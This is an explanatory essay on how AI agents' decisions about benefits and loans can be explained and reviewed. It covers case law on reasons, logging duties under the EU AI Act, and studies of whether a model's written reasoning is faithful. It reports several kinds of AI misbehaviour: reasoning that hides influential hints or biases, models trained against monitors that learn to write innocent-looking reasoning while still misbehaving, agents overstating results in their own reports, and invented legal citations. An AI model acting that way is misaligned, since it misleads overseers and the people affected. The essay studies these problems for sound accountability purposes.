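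The prompt was also important evidence. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for ending grants, and supplied them. A benefits agency could create the same problem by telling its agent to look for grounds to close claims. A stated reason such as income above the limit might then be contrived in the sense of Department of Commerce, because the agency wanted closures and the agent found a reason for each. If the agency kept a log, it would contain the instruction, whereas an official given the same instruction by a manager might leave no record of it.

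Other recent rulings concern invented sources. The Quebec Superior Court set aside a labour arbitrator's award because legal sources that do not exist formed the core of its reasons. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the court held that the parties were entitled to a personalised explanation, but that an award might survive if AI had played only a minor part. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) notes that the court also worried that AI would be too rigid where a case calls for discretion. That concern fits older rule-based software better than language models, which can be too inconsistent. An arbitrator is not a public agency, but a benefits claimant has at least as strong an interest in a personal explanation as the parties to an arbitration.

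In July 2026 a British immigration judge found that an asylum refusal relied on a Home Office policy note about Morocco that appeared never to have existed. The Law Platform reports that the judge thought the references looked AI-generated.

In Horvath v. Canada, a tribunal's reasons for taking away a man's refugee status failed because they relied on an invented quotation. Mach (2026) describes the case in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*. The tribunal quoted the Federal Court as saying that harassment is a serious crime, but the court had never said this. Judge Grant would have forgiven a forgotten citation or an accurate paraphrase. The invented quotation mattered because it settled the central question. Nobody raised AI in the proceedings, and the man's lawyer blamed carelessness. A claimant who finds an invented source in a decision therefore does not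 have to prove that a model produced it.

### Is an explanation written on request too late?

Suppose the benefits claimant asks for fuller reasons three weeks after the closure. The agency gives the log to a language model, which writes that the agency considered the employer's letter but gave it little weight because it was unsigned. Nothing in the log suggests that the agent noticed whether the letter was signed. This is an after-the-fact reason, meaning one written after the decision that may not be the real ground for it.

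An explanation written after a decision is a post hoc rationalisation if it supplies a new ground, but not if it reports the original one. Later explanations are an accepted part of the law. British claimants whose decision notice gives no reasons can usually ask for a written statement afterwards, and the GDPR's right to an explanation also depends on a request. In a 2020 case about immigrants who had arrived in the US as children, the US Supreme Court said that an agency may elaborate on its original reason but may not add new ones unless it takes a new decision. English courts take a similar approach. In the Ermakov case (1995), the Court of Appeal allowed a council to clarify its reasons with later evidence, but not normally to replace them.

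The agency can therefore tell the claimant that the €1,500 came from the payroll database and that the agent compared it with the €1,200 limit. It cannot add the point about the signature. The agency can check an explanation simply by tracing each ground to a log entry from before the closure. A model that writes explanations should have to cite the source of each ground, because it can easily produce a plausible ground that has no basis in the run.

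The agent cannot supply missing reasons later as a witness could. When an official's reasons are too limited to review, US courts can ask the official for a further explanation. The official may misremember or be less than honest, but at least took part in the decision. If someone later asks the agent why it closed the claim, the model has only the log and whatever else that person gives it. It can only interpret that material as an outsider would, even if the same model handled the original claim.

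### Does the logged reasoning count?

The reasoning in the log meets the timing requirement because the agent wrote it before closing the claim, and it would be much better evidence than an explanation written three weeks later. But it becomes the agency's statement of reasons only if the agency adopts it and gives it to the claimant. Similarly, a court would not normally accept an official's private notes in place of a proper letter.

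Long written reasoning also contains ideas that the model tried and dropped. Suppose the agent had first written that the claimant might have moved in with a partner, then found no evidence of this and turned to income. If the agency later lost the argument about income, it could be tempted to defend the closure by citing the partner instead. Chenery should prevent this, because the agency did not close the claim on that ground. To avoid such disputes, the agency could have the agent write a short statement of its grounds before the closure takes effect and send that statement to the claimant.

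The logged reasoning can also be used as evidence against the agency. The ChatGPT answers in the humanities case existed before the terminations, and McMahon used them as evidence of why the government had ended the grants. A benefits agency that relied on its agent's reasoning in some cases could not expect to dismiss it as a meaningless draft whenever it was embarrassing. The date of the reasoning does not show whether it is faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually influenced the agent.

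### Can an official approve an agent's reasons unread?

In the first Morgan case (1936), the US Supreme Court held that whoever decides a case must consider the evidence but may have subordinates sift and summarise it. In a later ruling in the same dispute (1941), it said that courts should not normally question officials about how they reached a decision. Together, these rulings make it hard to prove that a human official did not think about a case.

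An official who approves an agent's closures without reading them should not get the same benefit of the doubt because, as with the loan officer's one-page file, no person has considered the evidence. The agency's own system may also show that the closures went unread, since an official who approves 300 in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each.

Under the majority's test in Pintarich, approval without reading might not produce a decision. The officer in that case had reached no conclusion about the interest and did not intend the letter to waive it, whereas the benefits official does intend to close the claim. A court could treat that intention as enough of a mental process, though it would be odd if a click satisfied a test that is supposed to require one. McMahon's ruling suggests that a US court would hold the agency responsible for the reasons because it adopted them, even if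 it had not read them.

Reading only a summary is a more common and harder case. The UK Home Office uses AI tools to summarise asylum interviews and search policy documents. It told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only assist them (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries from April to July and that applicants are not told about the summaries. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the failures were.

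The Upper Tribunal, which reviews asylum refusals, requires the reasons to show that the decision-maker properly considered every factor that might favour the applicant. A caseworker who reads only the summary cannot consider a favourable fact that it leaves out, even if the interview transcript is available. The benefits official is in a similar position if the approval screen shows €1,500 and €1,200 but not the employer's letter.

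### How strict should courts be?

The argument for strictness is partly that brief reasons are weaker evidence of proper review when an agent writes them. When an official writes two sentences, a court can usually assume that someone read the file, knew the rules and could answer questions. An agent can produce the same two sentences whether or not the employer's letter affected its decision. An agent that misunderstands back pay may also repeat the error in every claim the agency reviews, whereas an official's error affects only that official's cases.

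The reply is that courts have never required complete accounts from people. Lord Brown accepted brief reasons, Goldberg v. Kelly did not require a full opinion, and judges rarely ask whether an official's stated reason was the one that actually led to the decision, even though people rationalise. A rule that required proof of an AI agent's real reasons but took an official's on trust could push agencies back to slower decisions with worse records. *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a post on the blog Administrative Law Matters, suggests that AI could even help officials write more intelligible and better justified reasons than they would alone, though it warns that lazy officials may misuse it.

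The reply is convincing about the length of reasons but less so about the evidence behind them. A letter should not have to be longer because an AI agent closed the claim. "We counted €1,500 of income in September, including €600 of back pay" would have been enough for the claimant to spot the mistake. But courts accept brief reasons from officials partly because of safeguards that an agent lacks, such as training in the rules and the chance to question whoever made the decision. An agency that removes those safeguards should have to replace them with a complete log and checks on whether the stated grounds are true.

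A stricter standard could achieve little if the agency can decide again. After Chenery, the Commission had to reconsider the case and defend a different ground. A benefits agency could rerun its AI agent in minutes, with the closure already on file and an instruction to give better reasons, and get a more persuasive letter defending the same mistake. To count as a fresh decision, the second run should start from the claimant's documents without the earlier outcome, and the agent should be free to keep the claim open.

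## What has to be recorded while the agent works

To explain an agent's decision months later, an organisation can use only the execution log it stored at the time. Suppose the lender's agent refuses the loan in January and the applicant asks for an explanation in June. By then the credit agency may have updated the score, the newspaper may have corrected its article about layoffs, and the model provider may have released a new version.

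### What the log has to contain

For the loan refusal, the lender would need at least these records:

| Record | What the lender could not find out without it |
| --- | --- |
| Model version and settings | Whether a fault that later comes to light in one version affected this applicant |
| System instructions | Whether the lender told the agent to assess the application or to look for grounds to refuse it |
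| The applicant's data as they stood that day | Whether the agent used a credit score that the agency has since corrected |
| Each tool call and its result | Whether the agent received all six months of bank statements |
| Retrieved documents, as the agent read them | Whether the layoffs article was about the applicant's employer or a company with a similar name |
| Memory | Whether the agent copied a figure wrongly into its notes, or used notes from someone else's application |
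| Handovers between agents | Where the €310 came from, and why it treats savings as spending |
| Thresholds | Whether the guideline was €350 on that day, and whether the agent could depart from it |
| Human interventions | Whether a loan officer looked at the bank statements or only at the one-page file |

When one agent hands a task to another, the lender should keep the exact wording of the instruction. If the first agent wrote "add up everything that leaves the account", the second agent followed a bad instruction when it counted the savings transfer. If the first agent asked only for living costs, the second agent made the mistake itself. The lender has to know which agent made the mistake to work out how many other people it has wrongly refused.

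Settings are easy to lose because customers often leave them at the default. OpenAI's developer documentation lists seven levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", and the default depends on the model. A log entry of "default" would mean little a year later, so the lender should record the level in effect.

The log should also show which documents the reviewing officer opened, for how long, and what the officer changed. A record that the officer approved the refusal isn't enough, because the legal dispute will usually be about whether the review was real. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, argues that even logs with tool calls and model versions fall short of the AI Act's requirements, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. The Act's wording doesn't clearly support this strict reading. But a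 lender that wants to rely on its officers' review will need detailed records of that review whatever the Act requires.

Each log entry needs a timestamp, so that a court can tell the original grounds from later ones. Any edits to the log should also be detectable, because otherwise the lender could delete the layoffs article unnoticed. Zhu and colleagues include verifiable logging among the safeguards agent software will need before organisations use it in critical settings.

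### Why ordinary logs fall short

Many organisations log only what they send to the AI service and what comes back. These logs can capture much of what the agent used, because its software often resends the whole context, including documents, with each request. But OpenAI lets customers refer instead to an earlier response that it has stored, and a lender that does this may have only the newest message in its own log.

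Such a log also misses what happens outside the AI service. The search in step 5 may have returned ten results, of which the software forwarded only three. A length limit may have cut off the last pages of a long bank statement. If the second agent runs on another supplier's service, the lender may have no record of how it sorted the transactions.

The record needs the text of each web page the agent opened, not just a link, because the page may change. If a newspaper corrected an article in February to name a different company, anyone who followed the link in June would wonder why the agent had opened it.

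Hosted models change quickly too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists breaking changes for customers moving from version 5.1, so an agent's software may need changes before it can run on the new version. If the lender records the version, it knows which model refused the loan, but it can't run that model again once the provider has retired it. A lender that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep a copy.

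### Written reasoning that customers cannot read

The hardest record to obtain is the model's written reasoning, because the largest providers no longer give it to their customers. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw text. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. By default, the newest models return no readable reasoning. Customers receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they can send back to continue the conversation but cannot read.

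OpenAI likewise does not return the text of its hosted models' reasoning, and offers encrypted copies for the same purpose. Customers can request a summary, but they need to check that they receive one. A user reported on OpenAI's developer forum, in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, that one summary setting had started to return nothing.

This is a fairly recent change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Some models that customers can download still show their full reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss is one, as a user points out in another forum thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

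For step 11 of the loan example, a lender using a current hosted model might have only another model's summary of the reasoning, or an empty field if nobody had changed the default. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but if a summary left out one sentence about the layoffs, the lender could not tell.

Anthropic says the reason for this is to prevent misuse, and it warns that several of its models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. The lender could still store a short statement of grounds like the one suggested for the benefits agency, but that statement is separate from the reasoning, and the agent may write it after deciding the outcome.

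The encrypted copies can also interfere with later tests. For some accounts, Anthropic rejects a request if anyone has changed the text before a block of reasoning. The customer can drop the block, but the model then continues without that reasoning.

### The AI Act's rules on logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor how the system operates, but the article does not require them to help explain a decision to the person affected.

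The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit decisions. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, concludes that developers have to work out what to record from the system's purpose and their own risk assessment. A provider could therefore log only errors and response times and treat that as compliance, even though the lender could not use those logs to explain why it refused an applicant.

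Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Providers have the same six-month minimum under *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Because the deployer's duty covers only logs under its control, a lender whose supplier holds most of the evidence doesn't have to keep the logs it cannot get.

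Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed to explain a decision. In the Austrian credit agency case, the complainant asked in 2018 about scores that included one from 2016. A deployer that had deleted its logs after six months would have had none left to explain that score. The Act does require a retention period suited to the system's purpose, and for credit that should arguably cover the time applicants have to complain.

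Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 for credit, employment and the other uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Article 86, on its face, has applied since August 2026, so for 16 months the Act may entitle applicants to an explanation without requiring anyone to keep the evidence for it. The gap could last longer for a loan agent that falls under the exemption for systems already in use.

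### Limits on keeping the log

The GDPR, by contrast, allows organisations to process only the personal data they need and to keep them only as long as the purpose requires. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, so it does not justify keeping everything.

A lender can still justify a longer period, since it needs the log to answer applicants and defend itself in court. It should tie the deletion date to the deadlines for complaints and lawsuits rather than keep logs indefinitely. The lender has less justification for keeping logs of approved loans that long, because few people challenge an approval. But those logs can matter in someone else's case, such as CK's, where the court's expert wanted other people's scores disclosed for comparison.

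The log also contains information about people who never applied for a loan. Six months of bank statements may name the applicant's landlord, a friend who repaid a debt, and a former partner who pays child support. The recipient's name may be the only sign that the monthly €100 went to a savings account, so the lender would do better to keep the full log under restricted access than to delete all the names before storing it. It should then remove other people's details from any copy it gives the applicant.

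An agent's memory makes this problem worse. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that recalls one user's health data in a later session. If the loan agent carried its notes from one applicant to the next, the log of this refusal could contain another applicant's financial details. The lender can prevent this by clearing the memory between cases.

### Turning a log into an explanation

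A complete log is far too long to send to an applicant. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, propose a way to condense one without losing the link between each statement and the evidence for it. Their framework uses only the log, so it needs no access to the inside of the model. It works in five stages:

1. Software converts the log into a standard series of steps and separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
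2. A language model splits the agent's goal into small requirements. For the loan, these might be to find the credit score, establish disposable income and compare it with the guideline.
3. At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as settled, judging by its next action, and which ones the log contains evidence for. It must point to a log entry for each proposal.
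4. Software with fixed rules discards proposals that lack valid support, then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence.
5. A language model uses the resulting report, and nothing else, to write an explanation of each step and a short summary.

The comparison in stage 4 gives each requirement *r* at step *t* a label:

*γ*ₜ(*r*) = *f*(*β*ₜ(*r*), *ε*ₜ^int(*r*), *ε*ₜ^ext(*r*)).

Here *β* is whether the agent acts as if the requirement is settled, *ε*^int is whether the agent's own notes or tool requests support it, and *ε*^ext is whether the tools' results support it. Each has two possible values, so there are eight combinations. If the agent had compared €310 with the guideline even though nothing in the log supported that figure, the label would be "ungrounded". "Missed external evidence" means a tool returned something relevant but the agent did not act on it. The benefits agent that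 ignored the employer's letter could get this label only if the list of requirements included checking for back pay.

The loan refusal would probably pass. The first agent used the €310 that the second agent reported, so the label would be "externally grounded", even though the figure is €100 too low. Vineis and colleagues state that their method does not assess whether the agent's answer is correct.

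They tested the framework on 548 logs from three agents that answered questions from two public benchmarks. For 32 of the logs, a human annotator wrote a reference report in the same format. A report's score was the share of requirements, counted across all steps, that it got completely right. The framework's reports averaged 0.816. When the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, filled in the format in a single attempt, its reports averaged 0.061, and 74% of them scored zero.

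That gap probably overstates the framework's advantage, since this is a small model and a stronger one might follow a long, strict format better. The ratings of the finished explanations are more informative. Human evaluators gave 97% of the framework's explanations a positive overall rating, against 31% of those the model wrote directly from the log. They judged 46% of the direct explanations unfaithful to the log, although many of them seemed reasonably complete. This is a good reason not to send an applicant an unchecked explanation that a chatbot wrote directly from a log.

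The framework scored higher on the researchers' own agents (averages of 0.904 and 0.842) than on logs from an outside dataset (0.644). The outside logs mainly recorded the agent's reasoning and did not show its tool calls explicitly. The comparison included only eight of these logs, so the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with less detailed logs being harder to explain. None of the tasks involved a decision about a person, so it is unknown whether a refused applicant could use such an explanation to find a mistake.

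### What a complete log cannot show

In these tests, an explanation counts as "faithful" if it matches the log, even if it misstates what influenced the agent. A complete log would still look the same whether the layoffs article had changed the decision or made no difference.

The framework doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it infers what the agent relied on from what the agent did next. It would connect the refusal to the €310 and list the article as something the agent had opened. To find out whether the article mattered, the lender would have to rely on the agent's written reasoning, if available, or repeat the run without the article.

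## Whether the model's written reasoning can serve as the reasons

A lender that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep everything the model wrote before it refused a loan. In the running example, that text compares disposable income of €310 with the guideline of €350 and doesn't mention the article about layoffs. The lender would probably like to copy the comparison into its letter and stop there. The argument for doing so has three steps:

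1. The applicant should get the reasons on which the lender took the decision.
2. The model wrote its reasoning before it recorded the outcome.
3. The written reasoning therefore contains those reasons.

Many researchers rely on something like this argument. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 papers about written reasoning (chain of thought). About 22% of them based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text accurately describes what the model computed.

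The conclusion doesn't follow even if the first two steps are true, because reasoning written before a decision may not have caused it, or may omit some of the causes.

### Did the model write before it decided?

The log shows that the comparison in step 11 comes before the refusal in step 12, but it doesn't show when the model became committed to refusing.

Some researchers look for early commitment with probes, which are simple programs that predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin put hints about the answer into questions and tried to predict which hints a model would use. Probes applied before the model had written a word predicted this as well as a second model that read the whole reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often settle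 on an answer early and keep writing, and Ye and colleagues, who found that the text loses influence over the answer in roughly its last quarter.

The loan agent could therefore have leaned towards refusal from the moment it read about the layoffs in step 6. If so, its comparison in step 11 would resemble a search for grounds to refuse, as when a manager who has already decided against a candidate looks for a gap in their CV.

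An agent has less freedom to do this than a model answering a single question, because it can't use a figure before a tool or another agent supplies it. Nothing before step 10 can have depended on the €310. But this only limits when a stated ground could have affected the decision, and an unstated one may have been in the context for much longer.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how these factors relate. It doesn't have to describe every internal computation. They require that each step matters to the answer, that the answer depends on the steps, that no critical factor is missing, and that the steps meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or legal rules. The last requirement is debatable, since a true account of bad reasoning would itself contain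 bad reasoning, and they concede that it isn't strict. For a refused applicant, the third requirement matters most, because the comparison in step 11 could be relevant and logical and still leave out the article.

Researchers usually can't observe directly what influenced a model, so they plant an influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and they check whether the text admits it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the measure as a formula. Let *a*ᵢ be the answer to question *i* without the hint, *a*ᵢ′ the answer with it, and *h*ᵢ the option that the hint points to. Then

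faithfulness = (number of questions where *a*ᵢ ≠ *h*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ and the text credits the hint) ÷ (number of questions where *a*ᵢ ≠ *h*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ).

Faithfulness is measured only on the questions where a hint changes the model's answer. If a hint changes the answer to 40 questions out of 100, and the hint is credited in the written reasoning for 10 of those 40, faithfulness is 25%.

A high score shows only that the model's written reasoning mentions this hint. The rest of the text may have had no effect on the decision, and it may omit other influences.

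The method goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position in the next question, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever option the models had picked.

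Lanham and colleagues tested the reasoning itself that year by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. If an answer stays the same when the reasoning is corrupted, it didn't depend on the reasoning. The results varied a lot from task to task. They are also hard to interpret, because the model might never have written the edited text, and it may respond more to the oddity of that text than to the missing step.

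### What the tests found

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the planted-hint test to models trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard exams. A hint could be a suggestion from the user, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a visual mark beside the option, an answer in the question's metadata, leaked grading code, or a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The unfaithful texts were longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness.

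These models still improved on earlier ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's model without reasoning training.

Young repeated the test on 12 downloadable models, whose reasoning a lender could keep. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. A lender could reasonably consider faithfulness when choosing a model, though even the best one left out about one influence in ten.

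Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since run the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, in *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026). Anthropic had stated in several reports on its models that the test no longer worked because recent models ignored the hints, but all thirty still followed some wrong hints. GPT-5 mentioned the hints it followed fairly often. The newer GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models but rarely mentioned them, so newer models are not reliably more faithful.

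The researchers could judge only a summary of the GPT-5.6 models' reasoning, and that summary may have left out the hint. This makes little difference to a lender, because it gets the same summary.

The scores also depend on which model judges the text. When Redwood Research used Claude 3 Opus to judge DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the result was close to Anthropic's figure, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same texts as much more faithful. In one contract law question, the metadata gave B as the answer. DeepSeek-R1 analysed the law, reached B and added that the metadata confirmed it. One judge classified the answer as dependent on the metadata and the other did not. A loan officer would face the same problem if the agent had analysed income and then written that the layoffs "also point to refusal".

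All thirty models acknowledged a hint less often in their written reasoning when it pointed to the correct answer. The typical gap was 19 percentage points, even after the researchers excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without help. If this carries over to decisions about people, the influences most likely to go unmentioned are those that agree with the rest of the file. The article about layoffs would be one example because, like the income figure, it supports a refusal.

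### Influences that nobody planted

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested for unfaithful reasoning without planting answers in the prompts. This makes their results harder for a lender to dismiss as artificial, since loan files don't contain planted answers either. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and asked each question separately. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model mostly gave the same answer to both questions and the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on that topic.

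Asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little between continents and wrongly answered no again. Each answer looks reasonable on its own. Similarly, an AI loan agent could count a transfer to savings as prudence in one file and as spending in another, and nobody reading only one file would notice the inconsistency.

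The rates were low for reasoning models: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 13% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Rewording a question may also change which facts a model recalls, which could make its answers inconsistent without necessarily making its reasoning unfaithful. However, these were short factual questions with right answers, and many lending decisions leave more room for judgment.

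The most relevant experiment tested loan decisions directly. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model first proposed features that might matter, without seeing any decisions. For each feature, the researchers produced two versions of an application that were meant to differ in nothing else, and had the model under test decide both. The size of the effect is

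Δ = *p*₊ − *p*₋,

where *p*₊ is the approval rate with the feature and *p*₋ the rate without it. They counted a feature as an unmentioned influence if the effect was statistically significant and the model cited the feature in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one but as outweighed by good credit in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women, by up to 2.8 points, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone, by up to 4.4 points.

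These effects are small for any one applicant, but 3.7 percentage points is a net difference of about 90 approvals in 2,500. The written reasoning would not help a lender identify which applicants were affected.

The study is limited because the applications were synthetic, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and each model made a single decision without tools. Two versions of an application may also have differed in more than the intended feature, although the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed features for reasons like this. Still, the experiment is much closer to a credit decision than an exam question is.

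The reasoning in that pair was probably incomplete rather than invented. The debt-to-income ratio may well have counted in both versions, with religion changing how much weight it received. A refusal letter that cited the ratio would then name a real factor but omit the one that changed the decision.

Even when a model mentions a factor, its written reasoning may misstate whether that factor affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds and then called them irrelevant to the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues count this as a mention, but a model's claim that it ignored something can be as misleading as leaving it out.

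### When the model needs to write things down

The best reply to these findings is that most of the hints were too easy to use. A model can use a hint like "the professor thinks it's A" without writing anything, so it has no need to mention it. When a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to work through those steps in its written reasoning.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It chose maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added clues to the answers. Some clues were themselves puzzles. One was an email containing a brainteaser and an instruction to add 4 to its solution. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

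Across 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A second model, which saw the problem and reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others.

This is strong evidence that written reasoning can help catch a model doing something complicated and unwanted. But METR counted a text as faithful if it showed every major step, even if it misstated where the information came from. In one of METR's examples, the clue is the sum 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. METR counts this as faithful because the text shows the whole calculation. On the stricter test of whether the text discloses that the model used a clue, the models were not reliable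 even with complex clues.

An applicant often needs to know where the agent got its information as much as how it reasoned from it. If the loan agent wrote "employment appears uncertain" and reasoned correctly from there, its written reasoning would show the steps but not that the doubt about employment came from an article.

A refusal of credit or benefits involves both kinds of task. Sorting and adding up 400 transactions takes written steps or a calculator, so the second agent's text would probably show that it counted the €100 savings transfer as spending. But an agent can form an unfavourable impression from an article, a name or a writing style, or compare €310 with €350, without writing anything down.

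In the benefits case, handling the employer's letter correctly meant assigning the back pay to earlier months, which takes a few steps. The agent skipped them and compared €1,500 with €1,200. Its written reasoning may accurately record that comparison, but it contains nothing about why the letter made no difference, which is what the claimant wants to know.

An error in the written reasoning may also be harmless. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates a length as 16, later uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change, and gets the right final answer. A lender that found a wrong figure in its agent's reasoning would still have to check which figure the agent used afterwards.

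For agents, some of this checking is possible. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the action, tool result and change of state that followed, so that people can see where what the agent wrote differs from what it did. If the loan agent wrote that it had read six months of statements and the log showed only four, the lender would know not to repeat the claim. The comparison works for actions and figures, which the log records separately, but not for influences such as that of the article.

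### The agent's closing account

The message in step 12 is a different text from the reasoning in step 11. An agent usually ends a run with a short account of what it did and why, and an organisation in a hurry will find that account the easiest thing to send.

Young compared reasoning with final answers in 10,506 cases where downloadable models had followed a misleading hint:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
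| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, a reader could have found the hint's influence in the full reasoning but not in the answer alone. The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B usually repeated the mention in its answer. Models often disclosed that they were following a professor, but much less often that they had used leaked information or stuck to an earlier answer.

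Young detected mentions by searching for words such as "professor", "leaked" and "source". This search misses paraphrases and can count a word used for another reason, which is more likely in a long reasoning text than in a short answer. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but these errors seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-OSS-120B's.

These were exam answers. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested something closer to the account an agent gives at the end of a long run, when it had two models spend thousands of dollars on experiments to invent a training method. The models' write-ups overstated the results. A research report gives an agent more room to exaggerate than an explanation of a loan refusal does, but in both cases the agent is describing its own work to someone who wasn't watching.

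This leaves customers of the largest providers with the weaker evidence, which is the model's closing account and a summary of its reasoning. A short statement of grounds written before the outcome takes effect is timely, but it can leave out something that influenced the decision as easily as any other closing account.

### Do people's reasons deserve more trust?

Barez and colleagues give three arguments that it is fair to demand faithful reasons from a model even though people rationalise too. People in important roles face checks such as documents, licences and cross-examination. Developers can train a model, even by accident, to write reasoning that differs from what drives its behaviour. And inspecting a model's internal activity is acceptable in a way that inspecting a person's brain is not.

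The point about training seems the strongest. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Baker and colleagues in which models penalized for suspicious-looking reasoning learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. A supplier could cause something similar by training a loan agent until its reasoning satisfied compliance reviewers. Reviewers would then learn the least from the reasoning that looked best to them. The point about inspection helps a lender much less, because a lender can't look inside a model that another company hosts.

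Łukasz Górski raises a more fundamental objection in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, arguing that the law does not require an explanation to give a decision's causes. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. Nobody expects a judgment to describe the judge's mood or brain activity, because others can test its argument whatever prompted it. If he is right, step 1 of the lender's argument is wrong, and so are most complaints about faithfulness, because the agent's reasoning would have to justify the decision well but would not have to describe how the agent reached it.

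The objection holds where a rule settles the outcome. If the benefits claimant had earned more than €1,200 in September, the claim would have to end whatever had influenced the agent. The claimant could contest the closure with the income figure, its source and the rule on back pay, and would gain little from learning what else was in the agent's context. The paper's comparison with expert evidence is also useful. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert has decided, and a bank that relies on a score should have to give its own reasons.

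It is much weaker where the decision-maker has discretion. In the pair of loan applications that differed in religion, the same finances could plausibly justify either refusal or approval. A lender that owed applicants only a good justification could send both letters and meet that duty. The refused applicant would never learn that one sentence about religion had made the difference. The US rule on reasons exists to discourage decisions like this.

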